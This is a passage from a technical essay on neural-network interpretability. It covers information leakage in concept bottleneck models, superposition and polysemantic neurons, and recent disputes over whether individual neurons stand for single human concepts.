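| Shapes3D: withheld information | 45.5% | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Shapes3D: task accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30.1% |
| Birds: withheld information | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Birds: task accuracy | 77.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10: withheld information | 19.8% | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% |
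| CIFAR-10: task accuracy | 72.1% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |

The drawn scenes show how much a little leakage can damage an explanation. With the weak penalty, the layer removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the withheld colours, yet the model was always right. With the strong penalty, it was right 30.1% of the time. Bottleneck models also kept information the task didn't need. They removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, a figure that fell to zero with even the weak penalty.

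The evidence from photographs is weaker. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed little of the withheld information, and for birds the change is not much larger than the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is still difficult for varied data.

### Random strings as concepts

Many newer bottleneck models get their concept values from a vision-language model, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, instead of from human labels. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a common design makes the choice of concepts almost irrelevant. If $h(x)$ is the image's activation vector, the concept layer computes $W_c h(x)$ and the output layer computes

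$$W_f W_c h(x) = W h(x).$$

The two steps collapse into one. As long as the concept layer preserves enough information about the image, the output weights can compensate for whatever the concepts are, just as they compensated for the rotated bird layer. With random strings of letters as its concepts, such a model reached more than 85% accuracy on photographs in 100 categories. Terms from Roman law worked equally well. (The original bird and X-ray models don't have this flaw, because several nonlinear layers precede their concept units.)

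Tapli and colleagues propose putting a ReLU inside the part of the network that predicts the concepts. With the ReLU, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on the same photographs from 85.5% to about 60%, where guessing would give 1%. The vision-language model's scores for a nonsense string probably vary systematically from image to image, and the network can use that variation. A drop in accuracy shows that the concepts affect the answer, but not that each unit means what its name says.

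They also propose checking a concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest matching scores, convert the scores to proportions $p_k$, and compute the entropy $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 match equally well. For the 100-category photographs, the average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The check separates good lists from bad ones less clearly for birds, where attributes chosen by people scored 4.31 and Roman law 4.49.

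The third proposal is to train the output layer to imitate a classifier that uses all the image features. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the classifier itself. But the classifier's answers depend on things that no concept covers, so imitating it could encourage leakage. Tapli and colleagues say that their models need further checks for leakage.

### The case for leakage

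These remedies treat extra information as a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that concept models are often not useful without it. For example, a list of concepts for classifying animals may omit "scales", and a model limited to the listed concepts will classify reptiles poorly. Complete lists are expensive to compile, and nobody knows in advance which concepts a future task will need.

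Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing "benign" leakage, which meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the extra information covers whatever the concepts leave out about the answer. Localisation means that each concept's own contribution to the answer stays in the component that a person changes when correcting that concept. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga trains the network to work with corrected concepts by adding a loss $L_{\text{int}}$, which is the task error after every concept has been set to its true value.

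Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on birds with only 22 concepts. A hybrid model, with 22 labelled units and 500 unlabelled ones, identified 73.3% of the birds. A model restricted to the concepts, with an output layer trained on their true values, identified 47.6%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, and corrections improved the hybrid too. They also shared, on average, 4.3 of the five units with the largest output weights for each species. Two restricted models that started from different random weights shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without $L_{\text{int}}$ shared only 2.0 with the restricted model.

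Another of these experiments qualifies the first view's account of what training needs. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with $L_{\text{int}}$ but no concept loss, so nothing directly penalised a unit for not matching its label. The chosen units came to track the concepts anyway. Given one bird with an attribute and one without, the unit for that attribute had a higher value for the bird that had it about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The network still needed concept labels, but only to supply the corrections.

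### When a true correction does harm

$L_{\text{int}}$ prepares a network for an expert who corrects every concept, but a busy radiologist might check only two or three. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) reports that meeting the two conditions for benign leakage doesn't guarantee that corrections help.

The construction in their proof can be illustrated with birds. Suppose a network must predict a bird's score, which is one point for dark wings plus three for a hooked beak, and only the wings are labelled. An unlabelled unit stores 0 if the beak value matches the network's wing value, and 1 if it differs. The output layer computes the beak value by comparing the two units. Now suppose a bird has dark wings and a straight beak, so its correct score is 1, but the network classifies its wings as pale.

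| | Wing unit | Unlabelled unit | Inferred beak | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 (pale) | 0 (match) | 0 (straight) | 0 |
| After the correction | 1 (dark) | 0 (match) | 1 (hooked) | 4 |

The wing value is now right, but the score is off by 3 instead of 1. Making the beak worth more points increases the harm without limit. Verghese and colleagues proved that this can happen even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds to any desired precision.

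A trained network need not store information so awkwardly, so they also tested hybrid models on bird photographs. They used 80 different sets of 50 attributes and made the corrections in 512 random orders. With $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 attributes reduced the average task loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss rose above its starting value at some point along the way. They then added a second loss,

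$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big],$$

where $\ell_S$ is the task loss after correcting the set of concepts $S$, and $i$ is one more concept. It penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

The 91.2% sounds worse than it is because it counts any increase, however small. The largest increase in each model averaged only 0.0054 before the new loss and 0.0004 after it. But these are averages over all the test photographs, so a true correction could still have turned a right answer into a wrong one for a few birds. Harm was greater when the labelled attributes left more about the species unexplained, which is also when leakage can help a model most.

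### Where the two sides differ

Both sides accept that real concept lists are incomplete, but they disagree about what a concept layer is for. Almudévar and colleagues want each unit's value to be fully explained by its concept, so they don't count the resulting loss of accuracy as a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that few people will use an inaccurate model, and judges interpretability by whether the concept predictions are right, correcting them helps, and the output weights look sensible. A unit that encoded the species as well as its concept could pass all three tests.

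The hybrid model is also an odd defence of leakage, because its 500 unlabelled units can carry the extra information instead of the named ones. Espinosa Zarlenga counts the unlabelled units as part of the concept layer, but they have no names, so they can't mislead anyone about what a name means. Almudévar and colleagues suggest a similar design for future work, with a separate variable for whatever the concepts leave out. The named units could then be free of leakage and the model accurate, but a person who read only those units would see only some of the reasons for the model's answer.

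### New data

Labels can make a network more reliable on unfamiliar data. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, compared with about 48% for the bottleneck models. Several species share each attribute, so each attribute appeared against several backgrounds, and the background was a poorer guide to the attribute than to the species. But the concept units still got about 7% of the 112 attributes wrong, compared with about 3% in the ordinary test. That is roughly eight mistakes per photograph instead of three or four.

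A concept label directly secures a unit's agreement with the label on the labelled examples. It does not settle what the difference between outputs of 0.71 and 0.74 means, since both agree with "yes". It also cannot separate two properties that always occur together in those examples, such as having black legs and being a crow. A unit that follows either one has the same concept loss, and the difference appears only when someone shows the network a crow with pale legs. Marconato and colleagues' test of alignment, in which a person changes one concept and leaves the others alone, requires the examples that such a data set lacks. The X-ray labels come closer to providing them than the bird labels do, because radiologists assessed the knees individually, and two knees with the same arthritis grade could have different labels for bone spurs.

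## How a network can store a concept that no neuron stands for

Concept labels tie a concept to one unit that a person has chosen in advance. Without labels, a network may spread the concept across many units, as the free bird layer does with wing colour.

### Patterns instead of single units

The simplest way to represent things in a network is to give each thing its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation. They wrote that it is easy to understand because the network's structure mirrors that of the knowledge it contains, and that many people had therefore assumed it was also the best scheme. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, described concepts as patterns of activity across a network's neurons. In a distributed representation like this, units and things don't correspond one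 to one.

Whether a representation is distributed depends on the concept. The concept-trained bird layer represents a crow as the pattern (1, 0, 1) across three units, but it represents wing colour in one unit. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, neurons in the networks that Hinton trained in 1986 also encoded interpretable features of the concepts. So the units in a distributed code can still stand for features that people can name.

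Neuroscientists have discussed the same two schemes. The "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother, began as a joke. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes a real neuron that became famous for responding to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. It also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*.

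### Word embeddings

Word embeddings are a clear example of a representation whose individual coordinates have no meaning on their own. An algorithm learns a vector for each word, typically a few hundred numbers long, from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Here is an invented example with two coordinates.

| Word | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| man | 2 | 1 |
| woman | 1 | 3 |
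| king | 5 | 2 |
| queen | 4 | 4 |

Each coordinate changes with both sex and royalty, so neither coordinate stands for either concept. But subtracting "man" from "woman" gives (−1, 2), and so does subtracting "king" from "queen". Therefore king − man + woman = (4, 4), the vector for "queen". Real embeddings follow this pattern approximately.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain why researchers shouldn't expect the coordinates to mean anything. As with the rotated bird layer, multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix $M$ need not change the model's output. Every coordinate may change, but the relation between the four words survives, because

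$$Mv_{\text{king}} - Mv_{\text{man}} + Mv_{\text{woman}} = M(v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{man}} + v_{\text{woman}}) = Mv_{\text{queen}}.$$

A single word vector can also combine several meanings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied words such as "tie", which can mean an item of clothing or a drawn match. They argued that its vector is approximately

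$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{clothing}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{match}} + \dots,$$

where each sense vector is the one the algorithm would have learned if someone had marked every use of "tie" with its meaning. In their mathematical model of text, a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it. If "tie" means clothing in 60% of its uses and a match in 40%, the average over all its uses is a 60–40 mixture of the averages for the two senses. A linear transformation preserves the mixture, so $\alpha_1 = 0.6$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.4$.

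To test this, they merged random pairs of words, as if every "banana" and every "door" in Wikipedia had become the same made-up word. They then used cosine similarity to compare the learned vector for each made-up word with the predicted mixture. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity was about 0.9 when they merged ten pairs and still above 0.7 when they merged 30,000, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

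Splitting a real word into its senses is harder, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to $v_{\text{tie}}$. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by making all words share one list of directions and allowing each word to use at most five. The best list had about 2,000 directions, although the vectors had only 300 coordinates. The five directions for "tie" were close to "trousers" and "blouse"; "season" and "teams"; "goalless" and "equaliser"; "wires" and "cables"; and "operatic" and "soprano". The last pair is probably a mistake, as a word's fifth direction often was. About 100 directions appeared to mean nothing, so the researchers discarded them.

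People can recognise most of these directions. Given a word and 20 possible dictionary senses, the method also picked out the true ones about as well as graduate students who were not native English speakers. But like Claude's emotion vectors, these directions came from human writing.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis extends this picture to the activation vectors inside a network. It holds that each feature has a direction, and that the activation vector for an input is approximately the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in that input:

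$$h \approx f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 + \dots + f_dw_d.$$

Here $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $w_j$ is its direction. If the directions are the columns of a matrix $W$, the sum is $h = Wf$. The features may depend on the input in complicated ways. For example, a network may need many layers to detect whether a photograph contains a hooked beak, but it can then represent the answer by adding a fixed vector.

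In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims within the linear representation hypothesis. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the feature's strength. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the units recovers each feature's strength. The free bird layer satisfies both, but a layer that holds too many features can satisfy linear representation without linear accessibility.

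The hypothesis doesn't cover every finding. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts across several dimensions. It notes that nobody knows how common these exceptions are.

### Two features on one unit

A layer of $m$ units has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. To represent more than $m$ features, a network has to let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This can work well when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

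Suppose one unit has to represent two on-off features, each present in 5% of inputs, independently of the other. The first feature raises the unit's value by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. The next layer recovers the first feature as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. This is correct whenever at most one feature is present. When both are present, they cancel out and the next layer misses both, but this happens in only 0.25% of inputs. If each missed feature counts as one error, sharing the unit produces an average of 0.005 errors per input. If the unit represented only the first feature, and the next layer always output 0 for the second, the average would be 0.05.

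The ReLU is essential here. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear readout explains only half the variance in either feature, however rare the features are. Superposition is therefore one reason a linear probe can miss a concept.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training actually produces such arrangements. They generated lists of artificial features, each of which was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network compressed each list into a shorter vector $h = Wf$ and tried to recover the original with

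$$\hat{f} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The readout uses the same directions as the encoding, and $b$ contains one constant per feature. Training minimised the squared error, and the researchers could weight errors on some features more heavily than on others.

Without the ReLU, the network represented the $m$ most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were usually present. But as features became rarer, it represented more of them, at first by giving pairs of features opposite directions, as in the one-unit example.

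### Five features in two dimensions

When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units on five equally important features, each present in 5% of inputs, the directions formed a regular pentagon. In a simplified version, the five directions have length 1 and are 72° apart:

$$w_i = \big(\cos 72°(i-1),\ \sin 72°(i-1)\big).$$

When only one feature is on, at full strength, each feature's readout before the bias is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the active feature's direction. The table shows the results with a bias of −0.309 on every feature.

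| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 on: before bias | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Feature 1 on: final readout | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 on: before bias | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| Features 1 and 2 on: final readout | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 on: before bias | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
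| Features 1 and 3 on: final readout | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 is on, the overlap makes features 2 and 5 appear slightly active. The bias cancels this, and the ReLU removes the negative values, so only feature 1 remains. The bias also weakens feature 1 from 1 to 0.691, but trained networks make up for this with slightly longer direction vectors.

The readout also works when two neighbouring features are on, but it fails for features 1 and 3. Their directions add up to a vector that points exactly along feature 2, so the readout returns feature 2 instead of the two features that are present. If features can vary in strength, no readout could avoid this confusion, because feature 2 at a strength of 0.618 produces the same hidden vector. If features are only on or off, a more elaborate readout could tell the two cases apart by the vector's length. Such failures are rare. When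 each feature is present in 5% of inputs, two or more are present together in only about 2.3%, and half of the possible pairs are neighbours, for which the readout works.

The first hidden unit is the horizontal coordinate, so its responses to the five features are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. It responds positively to features 1, 2 and 5, which makes it a polysemantic neuron if those features are unrelated. Neuroscientists usually call this mixed selectivity, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). Unlike the rotated bird layer, the pentagon can't be rotated to give each feature its own unit. A unit's response to a feature is zero only when the feature's direction is at right angles to the unit's, which can be true of at most one of the five. Every unit therefore responds, positively or negatively, to at least four features, however the pentagon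 is turned.

Superposition doesn't make every neuron polysemantic. The hidden units in the pentagon network have no ReLU of their own, so nothing encourages features to line up with them. When Elhage and colleagues added one, many units came to represent a single feature each. More units became polysemantic as features became rarer, and some networks contained both single-feature and polysemantic units.

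### How much features must overlap

For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, with $d$ greater than $m$, the total squared overlap has a minimum:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \geq \frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

The proof uses the table of all overlaps, $W^\top W$. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $d$, but at most $m$ of them can be nonzero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table. This sum is smallest, at $d^2/m$, when the $m$ eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting $d$ for the diagonal gives the bound.

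The minimum total squared overlap for five features in two dimensions is 5 × 3 / 2 = 7.5. The pentagon reaches it, since each feature contributes 2(0.309)² + 2(0.809)² = 1.5. But about 87% of this total comes from negative overlaps, which a ReLU removes when only one feature is on, so the total overstates the interference.

Overlaps can be much smaller in wide layers. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the squared overlaps must total at least 90,000. If that minimum were spread equally over the almost 100 million ordered pairs, each overlap would be about 0.03, compared with 0.309 or 0.809 in the pentagon.

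### How wide a layer must be

Small overlaps can add up when many features are on at once. In a layer of $m$ units, the overlap between two random directions is typically around $1/\sqrt{m}$. If $k$ features are on and all interfere with another feature's readout in the same direction, the total interference is about $k/\sqrt{m}$, so the width must grow with $k^2$ to keep it small. If some of the interference is positive and some negative, it partly cancels, and the total is closer to $\sqrt{k/m}$. The width then only needs to grow with $k$.

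In 2026, Garg and colleagues required a linear readout to work for every possible set of $k$ active features out of $d$. They proved that a width of order $k^2 \log d$ is enough, and that the width can't be much less than $k^2$. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout doesn't substantially change this, because if such a readout is positive exactly when a feature is present, a cut-off on the weighted sum inside it would separate the same cases.

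Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asked for less. For any one set of active features, random directions only have to give an accurate linear readout with high probability, which takes a width of order $k \log d$. The difference is large in practice. Suppose that 20 features out of a million are active, and the readout of every feature has to be within 0.5 of its true strength. By Vompa's formula, about 3,100 units are enough for a 99% chance of success. The construction that Garg and colleagues use to cover every set of 20 takes about 88,000. (Neither figure is the smallest width that would work.)

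Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for the toy model's ReLU readout when it only has to identify which features are on. With suitable directions, the readout succeeds for most random sets of up to roughly $m/\log d$ active features. It can be guaranteed to succeed for every set only up to roughly $\sqrt{m}$ active features.

A sparse decoder can do better than a linear readout by searching for a small set of features that explains the whole activation vector. A standard version chooses the strengths $z$ with the smallest total size that satisfy $Wz = h$. Mathematicians showed in 2006 that, with suitable directions, this recovers every set of $k$ features exactly when the width is of order $k \log(d/k)$. The search takes more computation than one layer performs, but Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can carry out procedures of this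 kind. A language model could therefore use features packed too tightly for any linear probe to read.

| Readout | Sets of $k$ active features it must handle | Sufficient width, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Every set | $k^2 \log d$ |
| Linear | Any one set, with high probability | $k \log d$ |
| Sparse decoder | Every set | $k \log(d/k)$ |

In all three cases, for a fixed $k$, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. But a network can't necessarily use them all. Garg and colleagues point out that a following layer of 1,000 units computes only 1,000 weighted sums, however many features the layer before it stores.

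### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemantic neurons can also arise in layers that have enough neurons for every feature. One cause is rotation, which mixed two traits in each unit of the rotated bird layer even though the traits' directions stayed at right angles. For this reason, the survey by Shi and colleagues defines superposition by overlap between feature directions, regardless of what individual neurons respond to.

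A network may also have good reason to use rotated directions. For example, it can multiply two numbers by using

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

and approximating each square with several ReLUs. Its units would then respond to $x + y$ or $x - y$. Someone looking for a unit that tracked $x$ alone would find only mixtures, although the layer represents just two quantities.

Nonlinear codes can have the same effect. Three on-off units could number eight species in binary, from 000 to 111. The first unit would then be on for the last four species, which might have nothing in common. This is not superposition, because adding two codes doesn't combine their features. The codes for the second and third species, 001 and 010, add up to 011, which is the code for the fourth. Vompa describes a more compact nonlinear code that works like computer memory, listing the index number and strength of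 each active feature. A small error in an index number would retrieve an entirely different feature, and such a code would be hard to learn through ordinary training.

Neurons can also become polysemantic by chance. The survey describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many units as features. Random starting weights sometimes favour the same unit for several features. Noise, or a training penalty that encourages sparse activity, can then keep those features together, even though each could have had its own direction. Researchers can't distinguish any of these causes from superposition just by listing what a neuron responds to. To establish superposition, they need evidence that a layer holds more recoverable features than it has units.

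### Whether the stored features are human ones

Superposition is a strong reason not to expect one neuron per concept. A layer that represents more features than it has units can't have a separate unit for each feature, and in the toy networks, features shared units when they were sparse.

Features stored in superposition may still be human concepts. Elhage and colleagues chose the features in advance, represented each one as a separate number, and trained the network to recover those numbers. If the pentagon's five features were dark wings, a hooked beak, webbed feet, a long tail and a crest, the first unit would respond positively to dark wings, hooked beaks and crests. No one would have a word for that combination, but every stored feature would be a human concept. The calculation would be the same if the five features were textures that nobody has noticed. By "feature", Elhage and colleagues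 had in mind a property that would get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, whether or not people have a concept for it.

A layer's capacity is large enough that a network doesn't have to drop human concepts to represent unnamed ones, which removes one possible objection to the third view. The network can add a feature for a texture that helps with only a few photographs, with slightly more interference. The toy model can't show whether networks trained on real data use their capacity this way.

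One of the toy experiments shows how the stored features can differ from the ones in the data. When two features always appeared together and were not sparse enough to share space with little interference, the network stored their sum and dropped the difference between them. A bird classifier might likewise merge a crow's black legs and its head into one feature. People have no single word for this combination but can easily describe it.

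Superposition suggests another explanation for some of the evidence that networks use non-human features. In the toy networks, vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input more than tripled as superposition formed, because an attacker could exploit the overlap between features. Faint noise may therefore make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon by causing interference between ordinary features. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of the problem this explains in practice. The explanation would also have to account for the networks that learned from mislabelled photographs with invisible changes and then recognised ordinary photographs. Interference could explain this result only if separately trained networks had similar overlaps. That is possible, since correlations in the data influence which features overlap, but the toy experiments didn't test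 it on photographs.

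## Whether single neurons in trained networks stand for single concepts

Elhage and colleagues could count the features on each unit of a toy network because they had chosen the features themselves. Nobody has a list of the features in a network trained on photographs or text. Some researchers have therefore looked for neurons that match human concepts from a list, while others have picked a neuron and looked for what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common. By 2023, many of them had concluded that most neurons don't correspond to anything a person could name. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped establish this conclusion argued that it was wrong.

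### Matching units to a list of concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced network dissection, the method behind Godfrey and colleagues' rotation test. The method uses a large set of photographs in which people have marked the pixels that show each concept, such as "airplane" or "grass". A unit in an image network has one value for each region of a photograph, so researchers can compare those values with the marked pixels.

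1. Find a cut-off that the unit's value exceeds in only 0.5% of regions across all the photographs.
2. In each photograph $x$, mark the pixels where the unit exceeds its cut-off. Call this set $M(x)$.
3. Take the set $L(x)$ of pixels that people labelled with the concept.
4. Count the pixels in both sets and divide by the number in at least one of them, adding over all the photographs:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L(x)|}.$$

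Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector of the concept it overlapped most, if the overlap was above 0.04. Freiesleben points out that this threshold is low and that even the best matches score only about 0.30. Suppose a unit and the labels each mark 1,000 pixels. They score 0.04 if they share about 77 pixels, so 92% of the pixels the unit marks don't show the concept. To score 0.30, they must share about 460.

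A unit can match a concept well and still get a low score. If the labels cover four times as many pixels as the unit marks, the overlap score can't exceed 0.25, even if every pixel the unit marks is correct. But units and concepts didn't match one to one, since up to 37 units matched "airplane". These units may have responded to different views or parts of airplanes, but a label that covers all airplanes can't show which.

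### Removing neurons, and training against selectivity

Network dissection tests only the first of Freiesleben's two conditions, coactivation. To test the second, functional role, researchers have to remove units and observe the effect. Freiesleben reports that removing matched units did only modest damage. This result is hard to interpret when dozens of units match the same concept, because the remaining units may make up for the loss.

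Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed the training instead. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

$$S = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the category it responds to most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for airplanes and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They then added a term to the training objective that either rewarded or penalised selectivity. In one network they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and in another, less selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network they tried less accurate.

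So networks don't need a neuron for each category they sort things into, and forcing them to have one harms them. The result is weaker evidence about concepts such as "wing", because a unit that responded to the wings of every bird species would have low class selectivity but still stand for a single human concept.

### Explanations written by GPT-4

Network dissection can find only concepts that are on its list. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI worked without a list by having GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller language model.

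1. GPT-4 reads excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, along with the neuron's value at each word fragment, and writes a short explanation such as "words about boats".
2. GPT-4 then reads other excerpts and uses only the explanation to predict the neuron's value at each fragment.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. About 5,200 of them (1.7%) had explanations that scored above 0.7, meaning the explanation accounted for roughly half the variance in the neuron's activity. The test excerpts mixed random text with text that activated the neuron strongly. On random text alone, only 0.2% of neurons had explanations that scored that high.

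A neuron can score low because it has no simple meaning, because GPT-4 missed its meaning, or because GPT-4 had the right explanation but predicted badly from it. These figures alone therefore don't show that neurons are unreadable, though many people took them as evidence of that.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known neuron that mixes unrelated things was in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. *Zoom In* presented it as an example because it responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts that neuroscientists had been discussing such neurons in the brain since the 1960s.

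Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, now thinks that he and his colleagues misread the neuron. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that early evidence of this kind misled the field. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate it, and that round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it doesn't respond to the face of a Dobermann or the shell of a snail.

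"V shape" is therefore a better description than "cat or car", which doesn't explain the pool table. The neuron does still respond to cats and cars, and Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make this clear, with the V shape as the feature they share. What the neuron represents may also depend on how later layers use it, as Landau and Keren argued about Fodor's dog-or-horse example. If its activity counts as evidence of a cat in one later unit and of a car in another, both uses are part of its role in the network.

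On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's claim that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. Cammarata suggests trying to describe a difficult neuron without listing nouns in order to understand it.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

If a network puts unrelated features on one neuron because they rarely occur together, the particular mixture is arbitrary, since the network could have combined them in many other ways. Cammarata thinks most mixtures arise differently, through what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first detects one feature, and during training it comes to detect related features and then others related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

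Much of his evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. He finds that 99 to 100% of them are when the network has later improvements in architecture but the same size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had several more specific neurons. If small networks packed unrelated things together for lack of room, their neurons should have looked more arbitrary than those in larger networks.

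Cammarata also withdraws the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. He and Olah had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this group. He now reports that none do, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right form.

The size experiment is good evidence about image networks, although it relies on his judgement of what is easy to interpret. The weakness of recursive generalization as an explanation is that a chain of small, natural steps can connect almost any two things. "Iy" and "do it yourself" have nothing in common as pieces of text, and a critic could reasonably count them as two meanings. Watching a neuron grow helps address this weakness, because the intermediate steps have to appear in the right order.

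None of this rules out superposition, in which the directions that represent different features overlap. Every neuron in a layer could have a clear meaning while the layer also stored other features as patterns across many neurons. Cammarata's evidence is relevant to how some neurons come to respond to a mixture of features, and to whether researchers have to separate a network's features before they can study it.

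### Counting neurons with one job

A neuron in a language model can have negative as well as positive values, and Cammarata examines each sign separately, calling it a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model made by Alibaba, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. They did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

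He also returned to GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that, using modern AI tools, he found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference from 1.7%.

The standards are a more likely explanation.

| | 2023 study | New GPT-2 XL sample | Qwen3-32B audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted | Neurons | Neurons | Poles of neurons |
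| Standard | A written explanation predicts activity with a correlation above 0.7 | One main meaning | One main job, possibly with related offshoots |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

A neuron can easily meet the looser standard and fail the stricter one. Suppose a neuron has the value 10 on 10 out of 1,000 word fragments, all about boats. It has the value 4 on another 100 fragments about other things and 0 on the rest, so the weaker responses make up 80% of its total activity. Anyone who looked at its strongest responses would conclude that it detects boats. But an explanation that predicts 10 for boats and 0 for everything else has a correlation of only 0.62 with the neuron's real activity, so the neuron would not have counted towards the 1.7%.

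Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately loosens the standard further. A neuron that responded to boats with positive values and to tax law with negative ones would have two poles that each stood for a single concept, even though the neuron stood for two unrelated things. If 90% of poles stand for a single concept, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have a single concept at each pole.

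Cammarata acknowledges much of this. In a note on the 90% figure, he writes that it depends on how weak an activation one includes, how deep the layer is, and what one counts as "one thing". A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. Auditing mistakes can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. The auditing tool gave a neuron for the *Titanic* several "unrelated jobs", but in many of those passages the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. In small samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He includes an overall number mainly because early readers wanted one, and he warns against relying on it.

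### What the critics dispute

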